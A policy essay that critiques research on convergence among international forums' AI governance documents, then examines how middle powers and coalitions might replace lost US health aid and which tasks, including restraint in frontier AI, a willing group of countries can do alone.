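*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), an essay for Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that much of the world is cooperating on AI while attention stays on the United States and China. Turobov found international bodies converging on similar priorities, although the usual account of the US-China rivalry suggested they would have moved apart.

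The essay sums up two reports that he wrote with Diane Coyle and Verity Harding. *Moving beyond competition* covers 714 documents from the UN, the OECD, NATO and the World Trade Organization, dated from 2016 to March 2024. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) covers 327 documents from APEC, the African Union, the G20 and ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian countries, dated from 2015 to 2024. The researchers chose the second set to represent forums with mainly non-Western members. More than a third of all the documents came from the OECD.

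For both reports, researchers used a language model to sort passages by theme, reviewed the results by hand, and then mapped which bodies shared which themes. In the second report, a theme counted as a priority for a forum if that forum's documents mentioned it at least eight times. All four forums shared ten themes, including education, work, climate policy and gender equality.

Turobov and colleagues conclude that different rules can achieve the same result, which they call functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, APEC stresses that officials should keep the final decision, ASEAN wants people told when they are dealing with AI, the African Union wants systems that fit local cultures, and the G20 relies on common principles. If these approaches protect people equally well, governments could recognise one another's rules without making them identical. That would be easier than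 the EU's approach to privacy, in which it has formally accepted the laws of only 25 countries in seven years, by the researchers' count.

The documents show what the forums want to discuss, but not whether their members behave alike. Some of the shared themes, such as "digital transformation" and "policy development", are so broad that almost any document on AI would mention them. Eight mentions is also a low threshold for a forum such as the African Union, which has 99 documents over ten years. The researchers did not measure whether someone in an ASEAN country can challenge an AI decision as easily as someone in an APEC country.

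The idea of equivalence is also too broad when the forums disagree, because almost any two policies would be equivalent if each only had to solve its own members' problem. The African Union and ASEAN emphasise domestic control over data, while APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders. Turobov and colleagues admit that nobody could merge these policies into one, yet call them equivalent on that basis.

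The forums are not fully independent either. Most ASEAN members also belong to APEC, and the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD. Some of the convergence may be governments repeating positions they had already taken elsewhere. Copying can be a useful form of cooperation, but it gives less reason than independent agreement does to expect the consensus to survive a political dispute.

The most important omission for this subject is AI risks. The researchers found that this theme was among the fifteen most common in the documents of the African Union and the G20, but not among the ten themes that all four forums share or the five more that three of them share. The forums agree more about using AI for development than about preventing disasters, as governments did in Delhi.

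J.P. Singh of George Mason University describes a separate analysis that supports the same conclusion in Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026). His team compared national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. The strategies of EU countries resemble one another, those of Latin American countries form another cluster, and Spain's has links with both. The Chinese and US strategies do not cluster with any other country's. So strategies are most similar among countries that mostly do not build frontier AI.

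The Bennett School's documents also end in 2024, before Trump's return and the largest aid cuts, so they don't show whether cooperation survived either event. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov himself asked whether the G20's shared norms might "erode because too few believed it mattered". The United States has since asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Even if regional cooperation lasts, it needs money. Critics object that the regional forums cannot enforce anything. Turobov and colleagues reply that training is a better tool than punishment, because a country without skilled staff cannot run complicated safety checks however strict the rules are. This is a good argument, but it makes regional rules depend on training budgets. They also recommend development finance for supervised trials of AI in Africa and Southeast Asia, and aid cuts could remove that money.

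### Who is replacing the lost health money?

The larger donors that might have replaced American aid cut their own instead. According to the OECD, Germany, France and Japan together gave nearly $9 billion less in 2025 than in 2024, after inflation, a drop about a quarter the size of the American cut. The EU replaced American aid to Ukraine, which shows that a group of countries can act quickly when it feels threatened, but donors let direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fall.

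The latest rise in WHO members' dues replaces only about an eighth of the American funding WHO has lost. Germany now hosts some of WHO's surveillance work, which may protect that work from closure but does not add health workers in Ituri.

The international vaccine bodies are better placed to carry on without the United States, because a few donors can pay for a product that many countries use. Besides Gavi, they include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds the development of new vaccines. But somebody has to detect an outbreak before doctors can vaccinate against it, and neither body's main role is to run the clinics and laboratories that detect outbreaks. Even the bodies that donors favour are losing some support, as Britain's smaller pledge to the Global Fund shows.

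Africa CDC can coordinate a response without waiting for the US government, and African governments have more say in it than in a foreign aid agency. Africa CDC still depended on outside pledges during the Ebola outbreak. Foundations can also move quickly, as the Gates Foundation did with an early Ebola pledge. But a foundation chooses its own priorities and can change them, so a health ministry cannot rely on its money to plan laboratories as it could rely on tax revenue.

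More organizations do not necessarily provide more help. Chatham House reports that the number of agencies giving development money rose from 227 in 2004–08 to 608 in 2019–23, while the average grant shrank. As budgets fall, these agencies may compete for funds and duplicate one another's work. The flexibility that Keohane and Victor value can also burden a small health ministry, which may have to write a separate report for every donor.

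### A coalition of middle powers

Chatham House proposes that Britain work with other middle powers, countries with influence beyond their own region but far less than the United States or China. It names Australia, Canada, Japan, India, the Gulf states and the EU. Together they would identify the worst gaps left by the American withdrawal in shared benefits such as health security, and fill some of them through joint funding or existing institutions. It also wants donors to merge overlapping programmes and agree on funding for several years at a time.

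One of its models is Unitaid, which Britain, France, Norway, Brazil and Chile backed to help fight HIV, tuberculosis and malaria with money from outside normal aid budgets. Unitaid shows that a handful of countries can create something useful when wider talks have stalled, but it added to a system that American money was also supporting, so it is not evidence that they could replace the largest donor.

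The coalition's main weakness is that several of its proposed members, including Britain, are cutting aid. Middle powers could still afford surveillance, the most neglected part of the work. America's entire investment in STRIDES, the USAID surveillance programme, equalled roughly 1.4 per cent of one year's British aid. A coalition that concentrated on surveillance could achieve much more per pound than one that tried to replace USAID.

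Defence budgets might supply some of the money. NATO members have agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence by 2035, including 1.5 per cent of GDP for wider security and resilience. Chatham House suggests reserving some of the 1.5 per cent for preventing conflict, and the same reasoning could apply to disease surveillance. One-fiftieth of Britain's 1.5 per cent would be about £900 million a year, or a tenth of its planned aid budget. Chatham House acknowledges the danger that ministers will relabel their favourite projects as resilience.

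Middle powers may have a different role in AI. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) asks whether countries with their own technology and enough freedom to deal with both Washington and Beijing can mediate between them. A mediator can host talks or suggest wording that neither rival wants to propose first, but it cannot make them accept limits.

### What a willing group can do alone

The answer depends mostly on what an outsider can do to the group's work.

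| Task | Can a willing group do it alone? | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and safety research | Yes | Members keeping the results to themselves |
| Stockpiles of medicines | Yes | Members keeping the supplies in an emergency |
| Technical standards | Mostly, if the group includes large markets | A rival group with its own standards |
| Screening DNA orders | Partly | A supplier that does not screen |
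| Outbreak detection | Only with the help of vulnerable countries | A country that cannot see an outbreak, or hides it |
| Sharing new pathogens | No | The country with the virus, or large manufacturers, staying out |
| Restraint in frontier AI | Only if it includes every country that can build it | One capable country that refuses |

Research is the easiest area for a small group of countries to coordinate. Keohane and Victor noted in 2010 that six countries accounted for about 85 per cent of the world's research and development, so a small group could coordinate most of it. Outsiders who use the results for free do not harm the group. A small group could also easily build a vaccine stockpile, but COVID-19 showed that governments tend to serve their own people first. A stockpile controlled by rich countries would therefore not satisfy the countries now demanding a legal claim to vaccines.

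A group can sometimes pressure outsiders into following its rules. Countries that joined a 1970s treaty on pollution from ships could keep ships that broke its rules out of major ports, and compliance rose sharply. A group of large markets could similarly refuse to admit AI models that had not passed a safety test. This would influence companies that want to sell there, though Turobov and colleagues point out that shutting products out hurts local users as well as foreign firms. It would not affect a system that a company or an army used only at home.

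A smaller group of countries would undermine its own outbreak detection by excluding countries with weak surveillance, because their outbreaks would become harder to see. Surveillance is close to a weakest-link good, meaning that its overall quality depends mostly on the countries where it is weakest. The group therefore cannot replace aid, because it would need aid to strengthen surveillance in those countries.

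AI restraint is closer to the problem Keohane and Victor describe in solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. One country could do it alone and the others would have to stop it, whereas most climate problems are hard because too few countries act. A club of cautious countries can set a good example in AI, but that does not stop anyone outside it from building a dangerous system.

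Some countries outside the two AI powers have leverage. The makers of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could together slow AI development even in a country that refused to sign any agreement. But they would give up valuable exports, risk retaliation from both powers, and, in most cases, defy the ally that protects them. Such a coalition is therefore unlikely unless the United States wants it too.
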